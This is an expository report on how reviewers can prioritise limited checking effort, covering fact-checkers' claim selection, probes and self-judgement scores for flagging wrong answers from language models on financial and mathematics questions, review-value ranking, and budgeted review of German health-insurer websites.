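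Elohim Monard Rivas and Naomi Mine, doctoral researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, studied the trial. They concluded that the first questionnaire helped users notice harmful possibilities they had missed and quickly set aside claims with little potential for harm. Their findings concern how fact-checkers made decisions and do not establish that the new choices prevented more harm than the old ones would have. According to CAMRI, the researchers also warned that different people and organisations would find it hard to apply the model consistently.

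Cunliffe-Jones acknowledges that consistency needs more work, and he wants independent researchers to compare the model's predictions with what later happens. This will be difficult because if a check prevents the predicted harm, the prediction will look wrong. Unchecked claims that the model rated as dangerous would be more informative. So would claims it rated as harmless, which Monard Rivas and Mine recommend keeping on record.

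Cunliffe-Jones based the model on 250 claims circulating in Africa that fact-checkers had already found inaccurate or misleading. As with the labelled WhatsApp images, the sample leaves out claims that fact-checkers never noticed. A useful measure would be the share of all harm from false claims that comes from the ones agencies check, equivalent to recall for harm, but nobody can calculate it without knowing how much harm the unchecked claims do.

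### Do organisations choose the same claims?

Fact-checkers that all consider harm and reach still choose different claims to check. Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026), in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, cite a finding that the American fact-checkers Snopes and PolitiFact matched on only 6.5% of claims between 2016 and 2022. According to Wikipedia's article *Fact checking*, Chloe Lim compared 1,178 checks by PolitiFact with 325 by *The Washington Post* and found only 77 statements in common, or 24% of the *Post*'s total.

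Low overlap does not mean the choices were arbitrary. If both organisations had picked at random from a pool of 5,000 statements, they would have shared about 77. If the pool was much larger, as seems likely for American politics, they chose the same statements more often than chance would predict. Organisations may also avoid repeating each other's work, which would reduce the overlap even if they agreed about what matters.

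How much fact-checkers overlap also depends on what counts as the same claim. *Specious Sites* (2023) grouped articles from unreliable news websites into broader narratives and matched them with a year of fact-checks from three organisations. Two organisations that check different statements can still be covering the same narrative, and by this looser standard the three often duplicated each other's effort. They tended to check a narrative around its peak in popularity and seldom when it had just begun to spread.

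Evidence is mixed on whether fact-checkers reach the same verdicts. Wikipedia cites one study in which three American organisations overwhelmingly agreed in their ratings, and another that found substantial differences among fact-checkers in the questions they asked and the answers they gave. A ranking tool trained on one organisation's past checks would learn that organisation's choice of subjects and, to some extent, its way of framing them.

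### Which communities benefit

A score that favours popular claims may also favour the largest group of users. Neumann and Wolczynski (2023) tested this in *Does AI-Assisted Fact-Checking Disproportionately Benefit Majority Groups Online?*, using a simulation based on a real network of Twitter followers. The largest community contained about 75% of the users. One of two topics mattered more to this majority, and the other to a minority community. A model scored each claim by multiplying its predicted check-worthiness by its predicted reach. Simulated fact-checkers examined the highest-scoring claims and removed the false ones.

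Neumann and Wolczynski measured how much the removals improved users' beliefs, giving more weight to topics that mattered to them. The table shows the average benefit under two ways of using the scores.

| Claims that fact-checkers take | Majority | Minority | Ratio | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores overall | 0.035 | 0.018 | 1.94 | 0.030 |
| Highest scores within each topic | 0.029 | 0.022 | 1.32 | 0.025 |

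Choosing within each topic made the benefits more equal but reduced the total by about a sixth. When Neumann and Wolczynski drew the training claims equally from each community, both groups benefited more, but the majority gained more than the minority, and the ratio rose from 1.33 to 1.86.

These numbers come from an invented world in which the two communities care about different topics and a single check removes a falsehood completely. Neumann and Wolczynski suggest using them only to compare the options. The concern has some support from practice, as a news editor told Procter and colleagues that missing claims confined to one community or area was "a source of enormous frustration". Full Fact's morning list resembles the second option because it shows the top claims under each topic, but broad headings such as health and education may not separate a minority's concerns from everyone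 else's.

### When software makes the first check

Most of these tools only help people find claims to check. RealTiCheck, which Arya and colleagues built, also tries to check them. It uses language models to search the web, judge whether each piece of evidence supports a claim, and combine the results into a label of "supported" or "not supported".

Arya and colleagues hired seven professional fact-checkers for six days to check 174 claims, all less than 24 hours old, and compared their verdicts with the system's. The results depend on a threshold, which is apparently the share of the evidence that must support a claim before the system labels it "supported". At a threshold of 75%, the professionals agreed with about seven out of eight "supported" labels (a precision of 0.88). At 25%, the system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.83 out of a possible 1.

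Arya and colleagues report these figures for supported claims, so the figures don't measure how many false claims the system caught. "Not supported" is also broader than "false", since reliable sources may not have covered a new claim yet. F1 was 0.87 on claims where the professionals were unanimous, which suggests that some of the system's apparent errors were on claims the professionals also disagreed on. With only 174 claims, though, the difference could be chance.

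In tests on existing datasets, limiting the search to mainstream news and removing irrelevant documents improved the system's average F1 across the two labels by 19.1%. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a similar finding for 15 language models on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims. The models did poorly even with web search and improved mainly when given curated evidence. They had to choose among six ratings, which is harder than judging whether a claim has support, and newer models may do better.

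When software makes the first check, effort has to be defined more carefully, because the human tasks take very different amounts of time. Reading a claim on Full Fact's morning list takes seconds, looking through evidence that software has collected might take minutes, and producing a published check takes far longer. The Full Fact editor whom Procter and colleagues interviewed said that at least three people had to work on each published check, and a fact-checker there said that the reviewer did almost as much work as the writer. A tool can therefore save a lot of searching but hardly reduce the total work behind a finished check. Any report of an effort-to-recall curve for such a tool should state which of these tasks it counts as effort.

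The calculation must also include claims that the software clears without human review. Suppose 300 of 1,000 claims lack support, and the software labels 600 as supported with the precision of 0.88 that RealTiCheck achieved. About 72 of those 600 would lack support, leaving 228 unsupported claims among the other 400. If people then checked all 400 without error, a curve drawn for those claims alone would end at 100% recall, but recall across all 1,000 claims would be 76%.

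## Financial questions answered by language models

Nobody knew how many of the WhatsApp images were fake, which made recall uncertain. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) ran a similar experiment on AI outputs with far more complete labels. Three language models answered thousands of questions about company accounts, and a program compared every answer with a known correct figure. Wang then ranked the answers by how suspicious they looked, to see how many wrong ones reviewers would find with a fixed amount of review.

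### Questions and grading

Most of the questions come from the FinQA dataset. Financial analysts wrote them about the filings of large American companies from 1999 to 2019. A model receives an excerpt with a table, picks out one to three values and calculates a result, such as the percentage change in revenue. A second dataset, TAT-QA, has shorter questions about tables in annual reports. Wang kept only questions whose correct answer is a single number, about 6,100 from FinQA and 1,138 from TAT-QA.

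The models were Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Each has eight or nine billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and is small enough for a company to run on its own computers.

The grading program accepted any answer within 2% of the correct figure. It also accepted answers that differed only by a factor of 100 or 1,000, because a model may write 12% where the dataset has 0.12. It never accepted an answer with the wrong sign. By this standard, 30% of Qwen3-8B's answers to FinQA were wrong, 32% of Gemma-2-9B's and 40% of Llama-3.1-8B's.

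To test the program, Wang had another language model regrade 120 answers. Its grades matched 90% of the program's "correct" marks and 93% of the "wrong" ones. Many of the disagreements concerned units and similar conventions, which the second model graded inconsistently. Wang estimates that 4% to 6% of the labels are mistaken, so the number of errors is slightly uncertain, but every answer has a label.

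### How each suspicion score works

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a few digits. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. The token log-probability is the logarithm of the probability of the token it wrote, about −0.1 if the probability was 90% and −2.3 if it was 10%. Wang tried the average over the whole response, the average over the final answer, and the lowest value within the final answer. Low values make an answer suspect. This score requires no extra model runs because the model already computes the probabilities, but users need access to them.

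For the self-judgement score, Wang showed the model the question, the filing and its own answer, and asked whether the answer was true or false. The score is P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)), where P(True) and P(False) are the probabilities that the model replies "True" or "False". If "True" had a probability of 60% and "False" 20%, the score would be 0.75. Calculating the score also requires access to token probabilities, and the model has to process a text about as long as the original question and answer.

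Measuring agreement requires only the text of the answers, so anyone who can send questions to a model can do it. Wang had the model answer the same question eight more times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counted how many of the new answers matched the original. Wang considered generating eight extra answers per question too expensive for routine use.

The probe uses activations, the numbers that a network computes internally for each token. Wang took them from a layer two thirds of the way through the network, where each token has 3,584 or 4,096 of them, and averaged each one over all the tokens in the response. The probe multiplies each average by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, sets the weights using answers already marked right or wrong. After that, scoring a new answer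 takes almost no computation. But only people who run the model themselves can read its activations, and they need many graded answers.

Wang also tested two variants. The combined output score comes from a classifier trained on the token log-probabilities and the self-judgement. The early probe uses the activations at the end of the question, before the model writes anything.

In each test, the probe scored answers about filings not in its training data. Wang found that splitting the data by question, which puts some filings in both training and test data, raised AUROC by up to 0.03. The WhatsApp experiment did not prevent the equivalent overlap, in which images from the same group appear in both sets.

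### Errors found at each budget

The table shows recall on FinQA when reviewers inspect 10%, 20% or 30% of the answers. The ceiling is the recall of a perfect ranking, calculated from each model's share of wrong answers.

| Model | Effort | Ceiling | Self-judgement | Combined output score | Early probe | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10% | 33% | 22% | 22% | 22% | 27% |
| | 20% | 66% | 37% | 38% | 38% | 45% |
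| | 30% | 100% | 50% | 51% | 52% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10% | 25% | 21% | 22% | 18% | 22% |
| | 20% | 50% | 36% | 38% | 33% | 38% |
| | 30% | 75% | 48% | 51% | 45% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10% | 31% | 18% | 21% | 22% | 26% |
| | 20% | 63% | 32% | 38% | 39% | 44% |
| | 30% | 94% | 44% | 53% | 52% | 58% |

With Qwen3-8B, about 301 out of 1,000 answers are wrong. At 20% effort, reviewers inspect 200 of the 1,000 answers and would find about 135 errors with the probe, 111 with self-judgement and 60 in a random order. The probe therefore finds 45% of the errors, compared with 66% for a perfect ranking. About 166 errors would remain among the 800 uninspected answers, so 21% of those answers would still be wrong, compared with 30% of all answers before the review.

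At this budget, the probe beats self-judgement by 7.5 points for Qwen3-8B (95% interval 3.4 to 11.6) and by 12 points for Gemma-2-9B. For Llama-3.1-8B, it does no better than the combined output score. Its recall of 38% for Llama isn't directly comparable with its 45% for Qwen3-8B, because more of Llama's answers are wrong, which lowers the highest recall possible at this budget. About 76% of the Llama answers that reviewers open would be wrong, compared with 68% for Qwen3-8B.

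The same effect explains most of the difference from the WhatsApp curve. XGBoost found about 71% of the fake images with 25% effort, well above the share of wrong answers the probe finds at 20% or 30%. The AUROCs were similar, at 0.82 for XGBoost in Reis's thesis and 0.79 for the probe on Qwen3-8B, but only 3% of the images were labeled "fake", whereas 30% of the answers were wrong.

The results on TAT-QA are much less clear. Across all answers, the probe and the combined output score are statistically indistinguishable for all three models. At 20% effort, the probe finds up to 7 points more errors than self-judgement, but the margin of error is about 12 points.

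### A tighter budget on mathematics questions

In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) compared a probe with self-judgement when reviewers can inspect only 5% of answers. They tested three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics questions, GSM8K (school word problems) and the harder MATH. Each model judged its own answers, and the probe used the model's activations at the moment of judgement. The ceilings below again follow from the share of wrong answers.

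| Model and questions | Wrong answers | Ceiling at 5% effort | Self-judgement | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6% | 82% | 26% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8% | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 18% | 28% | 12% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18% | 27% | 20% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 27% | 19% | 16% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49% | 10% | 8% | 10% |

The probe finds more errors in all six tests. Its lead is smallest on MATH, partly because there is little room for improvement. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe could hardly have done better, since almost every answer in the top 5% of its ranking was wrong.

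In one case, choosing by AUROC would have meant picking the wrong score. For Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K, self-judgement had an AUROC of 0.873 and the probe 0.858, a difference that could be due to chance, but the probe found 9 percentage points more of the errors at 5% effort. At 20% effort, Gulati and Wunder could no longer distinguish the two scores for this model and dataset.

### Confident errors

Models repeat some wrong answers every time they are asked the same question. Wang calls an answer confident if all eight resamples match it. On FinQA, between 15% and 23% of the confident answers were wrong, depending on the model.

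| FinQA | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident errors as a share of all answers | 19% | 5% | 14% |
| Confident errors as a share of all errors | 62% | 13% | 44% |
| AUROC among confident answers: best single output score | 0.615 | 0.550 | 0.624 |
| AUROC among confident answers: probe | 0.766 | 0.701 | 0.755 |
| Confident errors found at 20% effort: self-judgement | 23% | 7% | 22% |
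| Confident errors found at 20% effort: combined output score | 25% | 11% | 22% |
| Confident errors found at 20% effort: early probe | 38% | 30% | 34% |
| Confident errors found at 20% effort: probe | 40% | 26% | 33% |

The scores based on a model's output fall towards chance on these answers, largely because of how Wang selected them. If a model produces the same figure nine times in a row, it must be assigning that figure a high probability, so token log-probabilities are high for right and wrong answers alike. The self-judgement comes from the same network, so it is likely to favour the figure too. Agreement cannot separate these answers at all, since every one scores eight out of eight.

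Wang does not report how many errors a ranking by agreement would find within a review budget, but the counts allow an estimate for Qwen3-8B. Roughly 17% of its answers are not confident, and they contain 38% of its errors. Reviewers who can check 20% of the answers would inspect all of these, then have to pick the rest at random from the confident answers, finding about 40% of the errors. The probe finds 45% without generating eight extra answers. Agreement works much better for Llama-3.1-8B, which makes few confident errors. For that model, agreement has an AUROC of 0.82 over all answers, compared with 0.76 for the probe.

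At 20% effort, self-judgement finds hardly more of Qwen3-8B's confident errors than a random order would, and far fewer of Llama-3.1-8B's. The ranking for Llama is still reasonable. More than half of Llama's less confident answers are wrong, so sending reviewers to them finds more errors in total but leaves most of the confident errors unread.

Wang tried to cover both kinds of error by splitting the review budget between the answers with the worst combined output scores and those with the worst probe scores. This raised recall by at most 2.4 points over the probe alone. For Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the share of confident errors found at 20% effort from 26% to 16%.

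According to Wang, confident errors deserve special attention because users can discount an answer that looks uncertain. But a user who receives one answer cannot see whether the model would repeat it, and a wrong figure that would change on the next attempt looks just as definite as one that would not. The argument is stronger for automatic filters, which can measure token probabilities or agreement between repeated answers and would let confident errors through.

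### What the probe detects

Wang sorted the confident errors on FinQA by comparing each model's written reasoning with the dataset's worked solutions. Computation errors, where the model had all the right inputs but reached the wrong result, made up 38% to 53%. Selection errors, where the model missed at least one correct input, for instance by using the figure for the wrong year, made up 27% to 38%. Another 11% or 12% were sign errors, such as reporting a fall in profit as a rise.

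The probe's advantage over the combined output score was largest for computation and sign errors. It separated computation errors from correct confident answers with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.74, compared with 0.50 to 0.56 for the output score. For sign errors, the probe's AUROC was 0.74 to 0.81 and the output score's was 0.47 to 0.61. The gap was smaller for selection errors, and the probe had no consistent advantage for scale errors. Both methods easily recognised abstentions, which were answers stating that the filing did not contain the figure.

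A control experiment shows that some of the probe's success does not depend on what the model has learned. Wang trained a probe on the activations of a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights, which cannot answer questions, and the probe still reached an AUROC of 0.625 on 800 FinQA questions. A random network's activations depend on its input text, so the probe could use surface features of that text to predict which answers were wrong. Wang therefore measures gains from about 0.63 instead of the chance level of 0.5. The probes on the trained models reached 0.76 to 0.79 over all FinQA answers, a gain of about 0.14 to 0.16.

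The early probe's results also suggest that much of the ranking depends on the question rather than the answer. Among confident answers, the probe had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.73. The full probe, which also uses the answer, improved on this by 0.04 for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and hardly at all for Llama-3.1-8B. Because the model had not yet begun to write, the early probe cannot have detected a calculation error and must have picked up signs that the question was of a kind the model tends to get wrong.

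### Moving a probe to new questions

A probe that works on one dataset may rank answers poorly on another. FinQA and TAT-QA both consist of numerical questions about company reports, but when Wang trained probes on one and tested them on the other, AUROC fell by about 0.07 to 0.16. The transferred probes usually did worse on the new dataset than scores based on the model's output.

Gulati and Wunder found losses of 0.04 to 0.27 when they moved probes between their two mathematics datasets. After the move, self-judgement, which needs no training, did better than the probe in five of six cases. They had also changed the numerical precision of the models' weights and the maximum answer length, so the new questions may not account for the whole loss. But a company that updates its system may well change several things at once.

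A much simpler classifier transferred better between datasets, losing at most 0.03. It used seven surface features, including the answer's length and the number of digits in it. However, it beat self-judgement in only one of the six cases, so it was not a good replacement.

New tasks therefore need new labels. Wang's datasets came with correct answers, so thousands of labels cost almost nothing, but most companies would have to pay people to produce them. By a rough calculation for Qwen3-8B, reviewers would have to inspect about 26% of answers to find 45% of the errors using self-judgement, compared with 20% using the probe. The probe therefore saves about 60 inspections per 1,000 answers. Each probe was trained on nearly 4,900 graded answers. If grading an answer takes as long as inspecting one, the inspections saved would equal the grading work only after about 80,000 answers. The number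 may be lower, because grading also uncovers errors and a smaller training set might be enough.

### Current frontier models

Wang used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones and switched off Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode, which lets it work through a problem at length before answering. Stronger models would probably get more of these questions right, which would lower the base rate of errors. That lower rate would not determine how easy the remaining errors are to rank.

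Older evidence suggests that they might not be. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted errors by models of up to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts, but about as many that stayed the same across 15 resamples. A score based on agreement had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors and only 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones. The AUROC can fall below 0.5 because some correct answers vary, which makes them look more suspect than repeated errors. Probes also did worse on repeated errors, falling from 0.86 to 0.96 down to 0.75 to 0.86, although adding another model's activations recovered part of the loss.

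Current models differ widely in how often they guess. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) asks models factual questions on many subjects. Among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the firm measures how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. In September, it reported that this rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra.

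In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced some of the questions and corrected others, so older figures are not strictly comparable, but GPT-6 Astra's rate barely changed. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives 50% for both GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but only 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The rate does not fall with every release. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

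These differences change the base rate of errors. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and guessed on 11% of the rest, so about 7% of the answers it gave were wrong. If a model with the same knowledge guessed half the time, about 27% of its answers would be wrong. If reviewers can check 20% of the answers, a perfect ranking could help them find every error in the first case but only about three quarters in the second. The guessing rate doesn't measure whether a model would repeat its wrong guesses, and the test covers recall of facts, not calculation with figures in a document.

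Customers of these companies also have fewer scores to choose from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Confidence Comes from Experience* that most frontier models' interfaces do not provide token probabilities. Customers cannot read activations either, but they can still measure agreement or ask a model to state its confidence. The companies themselves can use probes, and Wang cites work on probes that already screen live traffic for safety.

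Ranking answers by stated confidence helps with some models but not others. *Concurrent Criterion Validation* found that accuracy rose steadily as it dropped the answers with the lowest stated confidence from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

*Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) reports that Sonnet 4.6 was 92.7% accurate over all its answers and 98.7% accurate over the most confident 30%. Reviewers who checked the other 70% would therefore find about 95% of its errors, compared with about 87% for GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence was so uniform that ranking its answers didn't help. DeepSeek-R1's ranking was reversed, with about 92% of its errors among the most confident 30% of answers. Reviewers could adjust for this by checking the most confident answers first, but they would need graded answers to discover the reversal.

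Zhang and colleagues try to correct a model's stated confidence using its past results. For each new answer, their method finds the 50 most similar earlier tasks on which the model stated a similar confidence and calculates how often it was right. The method then shows the model this record, prompts it for a revised confidence and averages the two numbers. In tests with four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method's AUROC was at least as high as that of agreement among ten samples in 23 of 24 comparisons. The method cost a tenth as much as generating answers. On agent tasks, withholding the 10% of results with the lowest confidence raised the success rate among the rest by up to 8.7 points.

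Another option is to use token probabilities from a second model that does reveal them. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) tested this on AI agents that complete tasks through a series of calls to software tools. When only one call per task could be inspected, ranking the calls by these probabilities got a deliberately planted error repaired in 92% of cases on one dataset and 65% on another, compared with 42% and 40% when the call was chosen at random. Planted errors may be easier to spot than an agent's own mistakes. On natural errors, accepting only the more confident half of the calls raised accuracy by 5 points on one dataset and 16 on another.

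## When the most suspect answer is not the best one to check

Reviewers find the most errors by starting with the answers most likely to be wrong. But some errors are easier to correct than others, and some do more damage or take longer to check. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore rank answers by how much good a check is likely to do. They describe two wrong answers. One looks very suspicious. It overstates what the evidence covers, and to correct it a reviewer would have to work out what the evidence does support. The other looks only moderately suspicious, but its mistake is a number that the reviewer can replace from the cited table. A reviewer with time for one check may do more good by checking the second.

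### Review value

Park and colleagues score each answer as

review value = r × c × h / q.

Here r is the suspicion score, c is the ease of repair, h is the impact of the error and q is the effort the check takes. Impact plays the same role as harm does when fact-checkers choose what to check. Ease of repair is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how clearly the evidence shows what needs correcting and one for how clear-cut the correction is. Ranking by suspicion alone is the special case where c, h and q are the same for every answer.

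One measure of a review is the share of wrong answers left unreviewed, which is 1 minus recall. Another is the share left uncorrected, which also includes wrong answers that reviewers inspected but could not correct. If reviewers inspect 40 of 100 wrong answers and can correct 15 of those 40, the first measure is 0.60 and the second is 0.85.

### A test with 720 answers

To compare the rankings, Park and colleagues took 60 facts from TAT-QA, a set of questions about annual reports that Wang also used, and 60 from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims with evidence. They generated several answers about each fact, 720 in all, and made half of them wrong. The correct answers matched the wrong ones in style, so that ranking answers by length or assertiveness alone could not succeed.

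Both rankings used the same suspicion score. To rank by review value, a program also compared each answer with its source to predict the type of error, then looked up the ease of repair and impact that Park and colleagues had assigned to that type. Fixed rules determined which errors counted as repairable. The table shows averages over 32 runs in which reviewers inspected 20% of the answers.

| Order of inspection | Wrong answers left unreviewed | Wrong answers still exposed after repair |
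|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.800 | 0.911 |
| Suspicion score | 0.605 | 0.881 |
| Review value | 0.600 | 0.716 |
| Best possible | 0.600 | 0.600 |

With 144 inspections and 360 wrong answers, even a perfect ranking leaves 60% of the errors unreviewed. Both rankings came close to that limit, so nearly every answer reviewers inspected was wrong. But reviewers found about 102 repairable errors when answers were ranked by review value, compared with 43 when they were ranked by suspicion alone.

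Ranking by review value also left fewer errors exposed at the other budgets tested, from 5% to 40%. Its advantage was smaller when errors were rare. With 5% of answers wrong, both rankings found about 84% of the errors, and the share exposed after repair was 0.551 with review value, compared with 0.632 with the other ranking.

### The errors that stay below the cutoff

The next table shows where the 144 inspections went in one run with review value. An answer with distorted scope might extend a finding about one group of patients to everyone.

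| Type of error | Wrong answers | Ease of repair | Impact | Ease × impact | Repairable | Inspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 60 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 60 | 56 |
| Reversed direction | 60 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 60 | 30 |
| Unsupported addition | 60 | 0.42 | 2 | 0.84 | 32 | 13 |
| Wrong conclusion | 120 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.60 | 0 | 45 |
| Distorted scope | 60 | 0.09 | 2 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |

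Reviewers saw none of the answers that distorted scope. The weights make this almost inevitable, because even an answer that is certain to distort scope has a review value of 0.18, lower than that of an answer with a 20% chance of containing a wrong number.

Severity-weighted exposure, which counts each unreviewed error in proportion to its impact, rose from 0.549 with the suspicion score to 0.668 with review value. Putting the errors with the greatest impact first could lower it to about 0.43, but reviewers would then find only about eight repairable errors. Recall is 40% under all three rankings, even though they leave very different errors in place.

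The best ranking depends on what reviewers can do with an error they cannot correct. Park and colleagues give credit only for corrections, but a reviewer who finds a wrong conclusion might also withhold the answer or pass it to an expert. If withholding a wrong answer is as good as correcting it, review value loses almost all of its advantage, and the suspicion score does better on severity.

### How much depends on the assumptions

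Because Park and colleagues constructed the errors, some had telltale wording. When they rewrote the answers to remove such cues, the difference in exposure after repair shrank from 0.165 to 0.077, mainly because the suspicion ranking improved.

That ranking was also unusually bad at finding repairable errors. About 30% of the wrong answers it selected were repairable, compared with 44% of all wrong answers. With suspicion scores from a stronger checker, ranking by suspicion left 0.767 exposed after repair, and ranking by review value left 0.667. Multiplying suspicion by ease of repair, without impact, reached the minimum of 0.600.

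Park and colleagues estimated the weights themselves. Adding 0.2 to both parts of the ease of repair reversed the result, with 0.888 exposed under review value and 0.881 under suspicion. This is probably because the change raises ease times impact for wrong conclusions from 0.60 to 1.26, above the 1.00 for wrong numbers, so errors that count as unrepairable fill the top of the ranking. When Park and colleagues changed the weights at random by up to 0.3, review value still did better in 84% of trials.

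The repair rules are also debatable. Under them, every wrong conclusion is unrepairable, but in a pilot with 100 answers, 73% of repairs to wrong conclusions succeeded. Only 30% of repairs to unsupported additions succeeded, while the rules class about half of those additions as repairable. More generous rules would probably narrow the gap, because most inspections under the suspicion ranking went to errors classed as unrepairable. No human reviewers took part, and Park and colleagues suggest replacing their weights with measurements of human review.

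Gulati and Wunder found a similar gap between how suspect an answer is and whether it gets repaired, this time with errors that models made on their own. They tested an automatic remedy in which a model solves a problem five more times and the most common answer replaces the original. For Llama 3.1 8B on 1,308 school mathematics problems, this corrected 120 wrong answers and made 28 right ones wrong. About half of the original errors remained.

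For such a remedy, it is best to rank answers by the chance of repairing them minus the chance of breaking them. The probe that Gulati and Wunder used estimates only whether the current answer is wrong. When they applied the remedy to the 10% of answers that the probe ranked as most suspect, they got 26% of the possible improvement over random selection for Llama and 66% for Gemma 3 12B. Some of that shortfall comes from the probe's errors about which answers were wrong, rather than from ranking by suspicion instead of by the chance of repair.

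### Unequal checking times

In the main test, every check took the same amount of time. When times differ, the formula ranks answers by value per minute of checking, which does not always give the best selection. Suppose a reviewer has 60 minutes and three answers to choose from.

| Answer | Suspicion | Ease of repair | Impact | Value before cost | Minutes | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
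| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.63 | 10 | 0.063 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 3 | 1.68 | 30 | 0.056 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.9 | 3 | 1.62 | 30 | 0.054 |

A reviewer who sorts by value per minute checks A and then B, for a total value of 2.31. That leaves 20 minutes, which is too short for C. Checking B and C instead would use the whole hour and give a total value of 3.30.

Mathematicians call this the knapsack problem. A computer can solve it exactly by considering one answer at a time and recording the best total value for every number of minutes up to the limit. The loss from sorting by value per minute is always smaller than the value of the first answer that does not fit. That loss therefore matters little to someone with a full day of short checks, but it can matter a lot to someone with time for only two or three long reports.

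A harder problem is that reviewers do not know in advance how long a check will take. Yang (2026), in *Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification*, simulated automatic checks of programming and mathematics answers. The policies estimated the work a check would take from the length of the question, but the actual work depended on the length of the answer. The correlation between the two was only about 0.3.

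One of Yang's rules ranked all answers by suspicion divided by the estimated effort of checking them. Another divided the answers into four bands by estimated effort and ranked them separately within each band, so that answers requiring more effort also got a share of the checks. On programming questions, the bands raised precision by 3 to 17 percentage points. On mathematics questions, they sometimes lowered it. With Qwen3-8B and a budget of 10% of the effort needed to check every answer, precision fell from 52% to 32%. Yang suggests testing both rules on a graded sample before choosing one.

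Higher precision does not always mean that reviewers find more errors for the same cost. For Qwen3-8B's programming answers at a 20% budget, ranking all the answers together meant checking 31% of the cheapest quarter but only 15% of the most expensive quarter, where 71% of the answers were wrong. Ranking within bands brought both shares to about 19%. By a rough calculation from Yang's figures, both rules found about 64 of the 279 errors. Ranking within bands took fewer checks, but more of them were expensive.

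People's checking times also vary. In one condition of the experiment in *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants took 55 seconds on average to review an AI response, with a standard deviation of 29 seconds. In the experiment, review times did not differ significantly between responses that broke the user's constraints and those that followed them.

The estimated saving can depend on how long it is assumed to take to check a flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates payment reviews in SNAP, the US food-aid programme. It compares ordinary review guided by risk with a combination of ordinary review and checks of AI flags. Where both approaches reached the target for reducing errors, the first cost a median of 8.0 times as much as the second if each flag took 2.5 minutes to check, and 4.2 times as much if each took 10 minutes. The ratio also fell, to 2.5, in a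 version where 90% of ordinary checks succeeded and corrected every error in the category under review.

### German health insurers' websites

When some checks take more effort than others, another option is to review in stages, using simple checks to decide which items get thorough ones. Möller (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites*, did this for 56,198 pages from 84 websites and sub-sites. Fixed rules and a low-cost language model sorted the pages, and a more thorough model review covered 18,215 of them. This produced 35,998 records, each describing a passage that may need attention. A program then searched the captured pages for the quoted passages and could not find 4,631 of them. In the end, the system sent 21,452 records to a queue for case-by-case review.

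The thorough model review could skip two thirds of the pages, but if a person needed ten minutes per record, the queue would still take about 3,600 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work.

Möller separated signs that AI had written a passage from signs that its content needed checking, because people also write misleading pages and AI-assisted pages can be correct. The queue received 80% of the records about legal framing, but only 18% of those about AI-related failures.

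Grouping similar records might save more work than ranking them. One pattern, medical contradictions, accounts for 3,938 records on 24 sites, and another, possible problems with health-advertising law, for 1,874 records on 67 sites. A lawyer who settled one question about advertising might be able to apply the answer to many pages, though Möller did not test this.

Some pages that the system set aside may also need attention. Möller had another model examine 300 of them, deliberately including many from groups where problems seemed more likely. It flagged 100 and rated 42 of those as serious candidates for review. It flagged 22 of the 60 pages chosen for their medical context, but only one of the 30 with generally weak signals. These results can't be used to estimate recall, because the sample was not random and no person checked the model's judgements.

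It is also not known how many records in the queue describe real errors. Two models each rated more than half of 182 flagged cases as having little current value for review, but these cases were not a random sample of the queue. Möller recommends tracking whether each record leads to a correction, a clarification, a rejection or no action. This would provide measured repair rates to replace the ones Park and colleagues assumed.

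### Checking an automatic grader

Automatic grading raises the same problem of choosing what people should review. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), a study of calculus quizzes, reports that its authors do not yet have a systematic method for deciding when a person should review a grade.

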